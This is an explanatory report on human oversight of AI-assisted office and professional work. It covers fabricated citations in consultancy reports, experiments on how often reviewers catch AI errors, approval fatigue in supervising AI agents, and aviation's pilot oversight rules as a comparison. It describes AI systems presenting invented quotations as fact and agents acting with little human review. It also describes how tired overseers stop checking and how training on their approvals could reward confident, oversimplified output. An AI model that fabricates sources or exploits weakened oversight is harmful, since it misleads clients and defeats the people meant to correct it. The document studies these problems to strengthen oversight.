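# Human oversight and accountability when AI assists office and professional work

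## What does it mean to oversee AI-assisted work?

Human oversight of AI means that people check, correct, stop or override what an AI system produces or does. Researchers spent decades studying how people supervise automation in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production before office software could write usable text. Oversight became an everyday issue in offices once staff began using general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT to draft, analyse and recommend. By mid-2025, 46% of US workers used such systems, up from 30% in December 2024, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts.

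In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) offer a working definition of oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor how the system runs and what it produces, and they intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. Because oversight is deliberate, somebody has to assign the job, so a colleague who happens to glance at a draft is not overseeing it. Gaube and colleagues also judge oversight by whether it makes harms fewer or milder, so ticking a box is not enough by itself. To intervene, a person needs enough understanding to see that something is wrong and enough control to change it. Review by someone with the knowledge, information, time and authority to alter the result is usually called "meaningful human review".

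### One report, from prompt to client

In a 2026 survey by Britain's Management Consultancies Association, 76% of firms used AI for research, according to Raconteur's *AI hallucinations pose serious questions for professional services*. Suppose a consultant writing a report types a request, called a prompt, into an AI assistant, a system that produces text, code, analysis or recommendations for a person to use. The assistant returns a fluent draft with footnotes, but some of the footnotes may be hallucinations, which are false content that an AI system presents as fact.

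In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a 237-page review of the IT behind automated penalties in the welfare system. The government paid Deloitte's Australian firm AU$440,000 for it. The Associated Press reported on Castanet, in *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*, that Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, found up to 20 errors in the review, including an invented quotation from a federal court judge. Deloitte did not answer when the news agency asked whether AI had generated the errors, but the corrected version disclosed that the writers had used a language system, Azure OpenAI.

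The user sees an error first and can remove it most easily, in this case by opening the quotation's source. OpenAI's terms of use require users to evaluate output for accuracy before they use or share it. But automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output and discount evidence against it, makes errors harder to catch. Nanda Min Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* describes a 2016 experiment with a simulated fire in which every participant followed a robot guide instead of a clearly marked safe route, even those who had seen the robot malfunction. A footnote with a real professor's name and a plausible title invites similar trust.

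The reviewer is a colleague who checks the user's draft before it goes out. Jack Castonguay, who teaches accounting at Hofstra University, told CFO Dive in 2025 that firms should review AI output as if an intern or new hire had prepared it. That advice is decent but incomplete, because an intern asked for the book behind a footnote can usually produce it or admit that there is none, whereas a chatbot may give another false reference. The reviewer also has to know the subject. Rudge noticed the first error without needing any knowledge of AI, because the report credited Lisa Burton Crawford, a professor of public law at his own university, with a book he had never heard of, apparently outside her field.

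The person who signs the finished work, often a partner in the firm, vouches for it by name. They can't easily recheck every reference in 237 pages, so they rely on the people below them. Requiring a signature therefore probably helps more with establishing who is accountable for errors than with catching them.

The firm behind all three chooses the tools and decides how much time staff get for checking. The EU's AI Act calls such an organisation a deployer. *Article 3*, on the European Commission's site, defines a deployer as a person or body using an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional activity. A firm with a sensible policy can still publish unreliable work. When KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents in 2026, its spokesperson said the firm expected staff to apply "human oversight to validate content". Yet only five of the report's 45 citations pointed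 correctly to their source, according to a GPTZero analysis described in The Indian Express's *KPMG retracts agentic AI study after researchers flag hallucinations, fake citations*. GPTZero sells AI-detection tools and gains from such findings, but the bank UBS and Britain's National Health Service also objected that the report's claims about their own use of AI were untrue or misleading.

The provider is the company that develops the AI system and puts it on the market under its own name. It can reduce errors for all its customers at once, but it does not check this particular report, and its contracts leave that work to the customer. OpenAI's business terms make the customer "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs", with human review "as appropriate". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, goes further for some legal, financial and employment uses and requires a human in the loop,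 meaning a person who reviews and approves the output before anything takes effect. In August 2025, Anthropic clarified that this requirement covers output that reaches consumers, not dealings between businesses, so a consultant's report for a corporate client would seem to fall outside it.

UK business leaders disagree about who is responsible when an AI-informed decision goes wrong. In a survey by the research company GWI, reported in ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*, 34% said responsibility is shared, 23% named the organisation, 22% the AI provider and 20% the employee who used the output. OpenAI's standard terms, however, place responsibility on the customer rather than the provider.

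The client can test a sample of references, ask whether the writers used AI, or withhold payment. The Australian department seems to have noticed nothing wrong before it published the report. Deloitte later agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee, and the department maintained that the report's substance and recommendations stood.

A regulator may be the last to check AI-assisted work, or may never check it. Management consultants as such, unlike lawyers, auditors and doctors, do not answer to a body that can discipline them. In practice, outsiders have filled this gap. Dagens PS's *Pinsamt för hela konsultbranschen*, a Swedish article from November 2026, lists cases at Accenture, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, and in each case someone outside the firm found the errors. The list includes only cases that became public, so it cannot show how often internal review succeeds. Accenture blames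 its faulty references on human mistakes, and GPTZero concedes that its analysis does not prove AI wrote the text. The same check should catch an invented source whether a person or an AI invented it.

### Five means of oversight

Societies have a few ways to make people in such a chain do their part. These ways are easy to confuse because a single profession may use them all.

| Means | Question it settles | For the consultant's report |
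|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Who may do the work? | Anyone; consulting needs no licence |
| Training | What must they learn? | Whatever the firm decides |
| Supervision | Who checks the work? | The reviewer and the signatory |
| Liability | Who pays for errors? | Chiefly the firm, under its contract |
| Regulatory scrutiny | Who inspects? | Usually nobody |

Licensing affects who oversees AI-assisted work. On an Oxford Internet Institute podcast, Johann Laux, who studies the law of oversight, noted that when an AI system recommends a treatment, a highly trained doctor is already there to assess it before it affects the patient. A human also decides whether to use text that ChatGPT drafts in an unlicensed trade, but that person may have much less specialised knowledge. A single rule requiring human review of the output would treat both cases the same.

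Training for overseers can be minimal. The AI Act defines "AI literacy" as the skills, knowledge and understanding that let people deploy AI in an informed way and recognise its risks. Laux described how an organisation might formally meet a duty to instruct an overseer by naming one and handing over two sheets explaining that bias and errors are bad. He argued that the organisation would have to test the overseer afterwards to learn whether the instruction worked, and that such testing is slow and expensive.

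Gaube and colleagues propose dividing supervision into several layers, so that it need not fall on one person. In a real-time layer, someone corrects individual outputs, as a radiologist does with an AI-written report on one patient. In a systemic layer, people look for patterns across many cases, which leads to changes in the system or how people work with it. A compliance layer is for enforcing legal and contractual duties. The reviewer at the consultancy works in the real-time layer. Someone else would have to notice if the same tool kept inventing court cases on every project, and many firms may have no one in that role.

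Liability gives people a reason to take care, but it can fall on someone who had no real chance to prevent the harm. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a collision. Htin gives the example of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 after its automated system failed to classify the pedestrian correctly. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television show, with negligent homicide, while Uber reached a civil settlement with the family. The driver was at fault, but Htin argues that people become less attentive when they passively watch a mostly reliable system for a long time, and the company had built the job around such watching. A junior consultant with an hour to verify a hundred footnotes is in a similar, milder position.

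Regulatory scrutiny depends on what an authority has the power to examine. Under the AI Act, national market surveillance authorities supervise AI systems as products. The Act's definition of a "serious incident" covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. An invented footnote in a consultant's report would rarely meet that definition.

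### Before, during and after

Oversight can also happen at different times. Before using the output, a person can read it and decide whether to rely on it. While the system runs, someone can monitor it, with the power to stop it. After harm occurs, review can include audits, complaints, refunds and lawsuits.

A person can check an AI assistant's draft before using it, because nothing happens to the draft until someone acts on it. An AI agent may not allow that check, because it carries out several steps by itself, such as editing files or sending messages, with few or no approvals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as a system that makes plans, adapts as it goes and acts on its surroundings "with little to no human oversight". Suppose the consultant tells an agent to research the welfare rules, update the shared draft and email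 it to the client. The consultant won't get to read the draft before it is sent unless someone adds a review step. Laux describes this change as the human moving from being in the loop to being "on the loop".

Proposals for agents therefore focus more on oversight before and during the work. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that reviewers need live access to logs and test results, clear routes for raising an alarm and possibly the authority to suspend the system. It concedes that such oversight is realistically possible only through automation, which moves the human further from the work. For irreversible actions, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) favours a confirmation prompt before any high-impact step, along with limits on the agent's autonomy that the deployer can adjust. While a person considers the request, the agent would pause only the steps that depend on it and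 continue with the rest, because organisations will be tempted to cut approvals if they become a bottleneck.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) is more skeptical of oversight that reacts to an agent's actions, whether live or afterwards, and proposes that people instead shape the conditions under which it acts. For the consultant, that might mean denying the agent permission to send email outside the firm. This safeguard works even if nobody is watching, but it doesn't prevent a false quotation in the draft.

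### What the rules attach to

Most existing rules govern a profession, a decision or a product, and few govern the act of relying on AI. For example, the AI Act's main provision on human oversight, set out on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, covers "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes certain uses in areas such as hiring. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and halt the system with a "stop" button or similar. An assistant that drafts a consultant's report would not ordinarily fall into this category, however heavily the consultant relies on it.

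Htin objects that even where such a rule applies, the law requires a human to be present without ensuring that the human can do the job. This is a little harsh on Article 14, which does require that overseers be able to understand and override the system. The objection applies better to the assumption that being aware of automation bias is enough to resist it.

An invented quotation from a judge can therefore have different consequences depending on where it appears. If a lawyer includes it in a court filing, the duties that come with the lawyer's licence apply. If an employer relies on it to dismiss someone, employment law may let that person challenge the decision. If it appears in a consultant's report, the client is protected mainly by its contract with the firm, and can use that contract only after discovering the error.

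## How well do people catch AI errors at work?

In experiments, reviewers have caught between 8% and 82% of AI errors, depending heavily on the kind of error. People usually notice a figure that doesn't match the page in front of them, but they often miss an error that they could find only by knowing the rules or thinking to run the right test. Most of these experiments planted far more errors than a normal office would see, so the rates are only a rough guide to everyday work.

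### Easy errors and hard ones

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 people in the United States a dull but realistic clerical task. Each person saw ten tables from company reports. Each table came with a figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions "according to the AI", which the participant marked correct or incorrect. The researchers had supplied these figures themselves, imitating mistakes that language models had made in earlier work. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

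Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong year or category. They caught 31% of the errors that required applying the rules on what counts as a company's emissions, even though those rules were shown at the bottom of every screen. In the consultant's report, a footnote with a dead link would be easier to catch than a citation to a real court case that doesn't support the sentence it follows.

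Half the participants also had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected a suggested one. This group rejected fewer suggestions and let more errors through. Bengio and colleagues fairly cite this result as evidence of automation bias, but they don't mention that the group also rejected fewer *correct* suggestions, so its overall accuracy was no worse (68%, against 66% for the others). The extra step seems to have made people reluctant to reject any suggestion, right or wrong. That matters more to an employer who worries about missed errors than to one who worries about needless changes.

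People sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they raised more false alarms. This finding covers fewer than half of the participants, because Beck and colleagues had no attitude scores for the rest. A bonus of 75 pence for the most accurate tenth of participants made no measurable difference, but the amount may have been too small to motivate people.

### Hiring and lending

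Advice about a person is harder to check than a figure in a table, because the reviewer often has no right answer to compare it with. Two large experiments on such advice differ sharply on how closely people follow it.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Each professional chose one applicant from each of twelve pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier either added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if the applicant they picked had done well.

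One group decided without AI. A second group saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality. A third saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both, favouring men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told the second and third groups which kind of AI they had, and warned the third that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, people relied on the generic AI no less than others relied on the fair one. Professionals deciding alone favoured women. Those using the fair AI showed no such preference, and those using the generic AI favoured men. Choices also shifted against Italians. The Commission's summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

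These professionals often went against the AI, though. Even when it graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that they showed "algorithm aversion", a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Although they mostly resisted the biased advice, it still changed whom they favoured on average. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants described their role as representing their employer, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

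Deference was much stronger in *No Thoughts Just AI*, an experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues. Their 528 participants were US adults recruited online, not professional recruiters. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, with work histories of similar quality. The fifth was plainly unqualified, so anyone who avoided that candidate had to pick two people from one racial group and one from the other.

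Without AI advice, or with neutral advice, participants favoured each group about equally often. When a simulated AI recommended only the white candidates for a high-status job, participants chose mostly white candidates 90% of the time. When it recommended only the non-white candidates, that figure fell to 9%. When the AI had a milder bias, based on measurements of real language models, participants' choices closely matched its recommendations, with no statistically significant difference. Even people who rated the advice as poor sometimes followed it.

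The design made it easy to defer to the AI. The résumés were about equally good, so following the AI never meant choosing a clearly worse candidate. Each participant also saw the most extreme version only once and had little chance to notice a pattern. Someone comparing hundreds of decisions would notice it quickly, which supports adding the systemic layer of oversight that Gaube and colleagues propose. Wilson and colleagues discarded the 15% of rounds in which a participant picked the unqualified candidate, so inattention is a less likely explanation for the results.

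Expertise may account for part of the gap between the two experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did work resembling their own. Money may matter too, because Gaudeul's professionals earned more for good choices while Wilson's participants received a flat $8.65. The 90% figure probably applies to people in a hurry, choosing between similar candidates in a field they don't know well, as happens in some offices.

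### Does better AI make reviewers less careful?

An older experiment, Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested this directly, using predictive algorithms instead of chatbots. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each for a software engineering job. He asked them to judge only the candidates' mathematical ability, because he knew the right answers from the international survey that supplied the résumés. He randomly assigned recruiters a perfect AI, a good one, a weaker one or none, and they knew which kind they had.

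Recruiters with the better AI judged candidates less accurately than those with the weaker AI. They spent less time on each résumé and more often simply chose the candidate it recommended. Recruiters with the weaker AI also improved as they went along. These effects came mainly from experienced recruiters.

Dell'Acqua explains the result with a small mathematical model of a rational recruiter who wants to make the right decision. Checking a candidate properly takes effort, *C*, measured relative to the value of a correct decision. After seeing the AI's signal, the recruiter believes the candidate is good with probability *P*. Checking is worthwhile only when *P* lies between *C* and 1 − *C*. Outside that range, the recruiter follows the AI and accepts a small risk of being wrong.

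Suppose half of all candidates are good and *C* is 0.1, so the recruiter checks whenever the AI leaves more than a 10% chance of error. The model then gives these results:

| AI's error rate by itself | Candidates the recruiter checks | Wrong decisions in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 80% | 1.0% |
| 12.5% | 41% | 1.6% |
| 3% | 10% | 0.7% |

In Dell'Acqua's model, halving the AI's error rate from 25% to 12.5% makes the final decisions worse, because the recruiter's checking falls faster than the AI improves. Decisions get better again with further improvement, so his work doesn't show that worse AI is generally safer. It shows that an AI can be good enough for people to trust it but still wrong often enough to matter. The model assumes that a recruiter who checks is always right, which overstates how well human review works, but Dell'Acqua argues that the tension between better AI and less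 checking would remain under a more realistic assumption.

It is less clear how quickly people become less careful about checking AI. Beck and colleagues made the first three suggestions either all right or all wrong, and this had no real effect on how participants handled the next seven. However, Bengio and colleagues cite research in which early experience with a system strongly shaped later behaviour. Three suggestions may be too few to build trust. Dell'Acqua's recruiters did not have to rely on experience alone, because he told them at the start how good their AI was.

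### Checking an agent's work

People who review an AI agent's output have to judge work they did not do and may not have watched. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Looks Fine to Me* with 36 people who knew at least basic Python programming. Each person completed six short tasks with a coding agent that edited the file directly. In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In two others, its code failed the automatic checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but still passed the checks. Everyone's instructions included a warning that the checks covered only basic functions.

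One task was to add up gym members' charges, refunds and cancellations. The agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants readily dealt with the failures that the checks revealed, but they found and fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). The rate ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the refund task. In 34 of the 43 misses, participants rated their confidence that the work met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. A reviewer's confidence is therefore poor evidence that the work is sound.

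Hardly anyone skipped the review. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the required check, but in 23 cases the extra checks were generic, such as rerunning an old example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect. In five of those 35, they didn't see what the evidence meant, and in another four they saw the problem but failed to fix it. An office that records only whether someone did a review would have counted nearly all the cases as reviewed.

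Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. When they fixed it, they also paused more between bursts of typing, presumably to read and think. Skill in the underlying work also mattered. Beginners caught 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers caught 57%, though these groups had only six and seven members. Frequent use of AI agents made no difference, which counts against treating familiarity with the tool as a qualification to supervise it.

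A visible failure may make people more attentive, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues rightly call the finding suggestive. Detection rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their earlier work turned out, though practice may explain some of that improvement.

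It is hard to say whether people in a real office would do better or worse. Some participants admitted that they put in less effort because the tasks felt unimportant, and a professional who could lose a client might check more carefully. But errors may also have been easier to catch in the study, because one task in three contained a silent defect and the code was short enough to read in full. Real projects are longer, and their errors are probably rarer.

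### Approval fatigue and the tired overseer

Many AI agents ask for permission before they act. After enough requests, people may stop paying close attention to what they are approving, a problem known as approval fatigue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) treats it as one of the main weaknesses in the oversight of agents. The paper cites several sources for it, including an Anthropic engineering post about a safer way to skip permission requests, but gives no figure for how fast attention declines.

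Before their main experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One described checking a system's work at first, then stopping once it had proved reliable. Another scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked in the background. These accounts make it plausible that people stop paying attention, but they can't establish how common this is. A high approval rate can't either, because a person who approves 98 of 100 requests may be exhausted or may have an agent that makes sensible requests. The useful measure would be the share of *bad* requests that people approve, and how it changes over a shift.

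Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to pursue a goal and monitor the agent at the same time, while the agent produces plans, tool calls and results faster than anyone can read them. People therefore take shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan describes. As they intervene less, they lose track of what is going on and may also lose the skills they need to step in. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an "irony of automation" that operators become less prepared for a system's failures as the system works better.

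Developers often train and evaluate AI systems using people's approvals. Mitchell and colleagues also worry that if tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training could reward agents for confident summaries and oversimplified plans, making the next round of oversight even harder. They do not measure whether this happens.

Critics might reply that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns pages to read, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise as a plan unfolds. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. *Looks Fine to Me* gives the critics some support, since people improved between rounds after learning what they had missed, but many offices never give reviewers that information.

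Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but they note that explanations demand attention, which is already running short, and that a wrong explanation can increase misplaced trust. Gaudeul's experiment supports this to some extent. Participants saw how the AI had graded each characteristic, including gender, and the biased advice still influenced them.

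The most ambitious objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once developers achieve alignment, meaning that AI systems do what people intend. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that systems trained on human preferences inherit the weaknesses of the people who supply them.

However, their slogan is stronger than the evidence supports. Much of the research they cite is about people who use AI for tasks such as writing essays, not people who have supervised agents for months. There is better evidence for the more modest claim that people gradually pay less attention to a mostly reliable agent, but it comes largely from small experiments and older research on other kinds of automation.

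### What a detection rate means for 1,000 documents

Suppose an office uses AI to produce 1,000 documents and a reviewer spends ten minutes on each, about 167 hours in all. An older AI system makes an error in 5% of the documents, and the reviewer catches 60% of those errors. A newer system makes an error in 1%, but the reviewer has grown used to clean drafts and catches 20% of the errors. These percentages are invented, but the detection rates are within the range found in experiments.

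| | Older system | Newer system |
|---|---|---|
| Documents with an error | 50 | 10 |
| Errors caught | 30 | 2 |
| Errors that get through | 20 | 8 |
| Review time per error caught | 5.6 hours | 83 hours |

The clients are better off with the newer system, even though its reviewer is much less vigilant. With no review at all, the newer system would let 10 errors through, and the clients would still be better off than with the older system and a fairly good reviewer. A falling detection rate therefore doesn't prove that the work is getting worse.

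At $100 an hour for review, each error caught used to cost about $560 and now costs about $8,300. Part of the increase is due to there being fewer errors to find. If the reviewer still caught 60% of them, they would find six, each taking about 28 hours and costing $2,800. The reviewer's reduced vigilance triples that cost.

Spending $8,300 is worthwhile if the error would lose a lawsuit, but not if it is a misplaced comma. A manager who sees only two corrections in 167 hours, and doesn't know that eight errors got through, will be tempted to cancel the review or cut it to two minutes a document.

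### When the reviewer makes things worse

The table leaves out false alarms. A reviewer who wrongly changes 1% of the newer system's 990 sound documents adds about ten errors while removing two. Review improves accuracy only if it removes more errors than it adds, so the reviewer must spoil fewer than about one in 500 sound documents with the newer system, compared with one in 32 with the older one. To remain useful as AI improves, a reviewer has to become more careful about making changes.

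In several experiments, people spoiled good AI output. Beck and colleagues found that only 21% of participants accepted the AI's correct figure for a table from BlackBerry, the phone maker. Recognizing that it was correct required knowledge of how companies account for purchased electricity. Dell'Acqua's experienced recruiters improved on the weaker AI's advice, but departing from its advice hurt their results when the AI was perfect, and with better AI they did worse than inexperienced colleagues. Gaudeul's professionals earned no more with an AI than without one, although most would have earned significantly more by following it every time. This estimate may overstate the AI's advantage, because the researchers trained it on results from the same group of applicants and had no separate test set.

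*Building Medical Superintelligence* describes a study that Microsoft published in the journal *Science* in October 2026. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed 83% of a set of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while generalist physicians with reference materials correctly diagnosed 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. If the AI and a physician made their mistakes independently on the hard cases, only the AI would be right in about 53 cases out of 100 and only the physician in about 6, so a physician who overruled the AI at every disagreement would do a lot of harm.

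But the study compared physicians with an AI and did not test physicians reviewing one. A reviewer who can read the AI's reasoning may recognise a mistake that they would have made alone. The cases were also simulations, in which the AI and the physicians asked questions and ordered tests. Unlike simulated patients, real ones may forget to mention a medicine or look worse than their notes suggest, and a doctor in the room is better placed to notice. The results make a good case against letting a generalist freely overrule the AI on a hard diagnosis, but a much weaker one for removing the doctor.

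People also want more from a reviewer than accuracy. Most of the professionals in Gaudeul's study would have earned the most by following the AI every time, but for a third of them that meant following the AI that marked women down.

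## How does aviation oversee pilots who rely on automation?

US airline pilots spend most of a flight supervising automation. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit by the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General, reports that senior officials at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, estimate that pilots use automated systems 90% of the time. The officials added that no industry-wide analysis supports the figure. Each pilot holds an individual licence, repeats tests throughout a career and works beside a second pilot whose job is to monitor. These controls show more reliably that a pilot can fly than that the pilot will notice when the automation goes wrong.

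### Licence, aircraft type and health

After Colgan Air flight 3407 crashed near Buffalo, New York, in February 2009, killing 50 people, Congress told the FAA to raise the entry standard for airline pilots. At the time, a first officer, who flies as the captain's deputy, could join an airline with a commercial licence and about 250 hours of flying. The FAA's *Pilot Certification and Qualification Requirements for Air Carrier Operations* (2013) requires first officers to hold an airline transport pilot certificate, which captains already needed. Applicants must normally be at least 23 and have 1,500 hours as a pilot. At least 500 of those hours must be cross-country and 100 at night, according to Angle of Attack's *Aeronautical Experience*, a flight school's copy of the rule.

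Former military pilots need only 750 hours, and graduates of approved aviation degrees need only 1,000 or 1,250. They receive a restricted certificate that lets them serve as first officers from age 21, according to Angle of Attack's *FAR Decoded*. To become a captain, a pilot needs the full certificate and another 1,000 hours in airline flying or a comparable role.

The 1,500-hour requirement probably does not address the failure that prompted it. Both Colgan pilots already had well over 1,500 hours. Neither noticed the aircraft slowing down, and when a stall warning went off, the captain pulled back on the controls, which made the stall worse. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates US aviation accidents, concluded that the crew's monitoring errors showed a need for specific training in active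 monitoring. Many new pilots build their hours by teaching in small aircraft, which is good practice at flying by hand but probably poor preparation for monitoring a flight computer.

A pilot also needs a type rating, a qualification to fly one model of aircraft, such as the Boeing 737. After passing the test, a pilot new to airline jets flies at least 25 hours supervised by a check pilot, an experienced pilot whom the FAA has approved to evaluate others. The eCFR's *Part 121*, the government's online edition of its airline rules, normally requires one of the two pilots to have at least 75 hours on the type. If the first officer has fewer than 100 hours on it, the captain must make the takeoffs and landings in poor visibility, on a snowy runway or in a strong crosswind, unless the captain is a check pilot.

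Autopilots differ between aircraft models, so pilots learn what a particular system will and won't do when they qualify on that type of aircraft. This training guards against trusting automation out of ignorance, but it does less to help when a pilot understands the system well and has stopped watching it.

Pilots must carry a current medical certificate. Captains need the strictest class, which they renew every year, or every six months from the age of 40. Pilots must stop flying for airlines at 65. The medical examination can detect a failing heart or eyesight, but it does not test whether a healthy pilot relies too much on the autopilot.

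### Tests that repeat

Airline pilots must keep proving their ability through recurrent training, the training and testing that a licensed person must repeat at fixed intervals to keep working. The standard requirements for a captain are listed below.

| What a captain must do | How often |
|---|---|
| Make three takeoffs and landings in the aircraft type | Every 90 days |
| Pass a proficiency check or complete a simulator course | Every 6 months |
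| Pass a proficiency check | Every 12 months |
| Pass a line check, flying a typical route | Every 12 months |
| Complete recurrent ground and flight training | Every 12 months |
| Practise manual flying and stall recovery in a simulator | Every 24 months |
| Practise recovering from a bounced landing | Every 36 months |

First officers have a lighter schedule of checks and may replace some of them with simulator courses. Many large airlines instead use a programme that lets the FAA approve other intervals between checks.

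Check pilots do most of the testing. They must have the knowledge and demonstrated ability to certify other pilots' skills, according to the FAA's *Removal of Check Pilot Medical Certificate Requirement* (2024). They usually work for the airline whose pilots they test, which is a conflict of interest. However, the FAA approves each check pilot individually, and its own inspectors can give the checks too. A pilot who fails a manoeuvre may receive extra training and try again in the same session. One who still can't do it cannot fly for the airline until they pass.

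The rules also check the training itself. An airline may let pilots finish flight training early if an instructor recommends them and they pass the test. It may not do this at any training base where pilots failed 20% of such tests in the previous six months, until the FAA finds that training there has improved.

The manual-flying exercises deal most directly with over-reliance. Pilots practise slow flight, instrument departures and arrivals, stall recovery, and flying by hand without reliable airspeed readings. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The crew stalled the aircraft and all 228 people on board died. A pilot who has rehearsed that situation should have a better chance of recovering, but two years can pass between rehearsals.

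The 90-day rule is weaker than it could be, because pilots can do the three takeoffs and landings in a simulator and the rule does not specify how much of the flying they must do by hand.

Nuclear power has a similar system. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long licensed reactor operators individually, for a particular plant, after a written examination and an operating test. Its rules have required a medical examination every two years and continuous requalification, with an operating test every year and a written examination at least every two. Operators who work too few shifts in a quarter must spend time under supervision before returning to the controls. The plant's own staff give most of the requalification tests, much as check pilots do at airlines, and the regulator inspects the testing.

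### Two pilots and a limited working day

A US airline must put at least two pilots in the cockpit and designate one as captain. At any moment, one of them is the "pilot flying" and the other is the "pilot monitoring". The eCFR's *Subpart T* legally requires a pilot who is at the controls but not flying to carry out the monitoring duties in the airline's manual. These typically include checking the flight path, the autopilot's settings and the other pilot's actions.

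The pilot flying keeps control of the aircraft even when the autopilot is on, according to the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), a guidance document for airlines. This settles in advance who is responsible, so neither pilot can assume that responsibility has passed to the autopilot. When a person works with an AI agent, it is often unclear who is responsible.

Other rules protect pilots' attention. During taxi, takeoff and landing, and in other flight below 10,000 feet except cruise, pilots may not do anything that could distract them, including eating or chatting about matters unrelated to the flight. They may never use a phone or laptop for personal purposes while at their stations. One user in the Dissanayake interviews scrolled through videos while a coding agent worked in the background, which would be illegal for a pilot in the cockpit.

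Captains have a duty to notice problems and the power to act on them. They are responsible for the safety of everyone on board and have full authority over the crew. In an emergency, a captain may break the FAA's rules as far as safety requires, but must send the FAA a written report of any deviation within ten days of returning home.

Fatigue makes people worse at monitoring, so the law limits pilots' hours. For a crew without relief pilots, the eCFR's *Table B to Part 117* limits duty periods to between 9 and 14 hours, depending on the starting time and the number of flights. A pilot who starts at 8 a.m. and makes one or two flights may be on duty for 14 hours, while one who starts at 2 a.m. may be on duty for nine. The eCFR's *§ 117.23 Cumulative limitations* also caps duty at 60 hours in a week and 190 in four weeks, and flying at 100 hours in four weeks and 1,000 in a year. The airline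 may not schedule a pilot beyond these caps and the pilot may not accept such an assignment, so both are responsible for following them. The rules are optional for cargo airlines.

These limits are set in hours and don't account for attention. A two-pilot crew can legally fly for eight hours, nearly all of them spent watching a reliable autopilot, and the evidence on passive monitoring suggests that their attention will slip long before then.

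### Recorders, reports and investigators

Airliners carry one recorder for flight data, including whether the autopilot was engaged, and another for cockpit sound. Congress voted in 2024 to extend the sound recording from two hours to 25. After a crash, investigators can often work out what the automation was doing, what the pilots said about it and when they noticed a problem.

In Flight Operations Quality Assurance programmes, airlines analyse recordings from ordinary flights to find patterns such as steep or fast approaches. The FAA generally cannot use this information to punish pilots unless they acted criminally or deliberately. Airlines could also use the data to measure how often their pilots fly by hand, but only two of the nine airlines that the DOT Office of Inspector General visited had analysed their pilots' use of autopilot.

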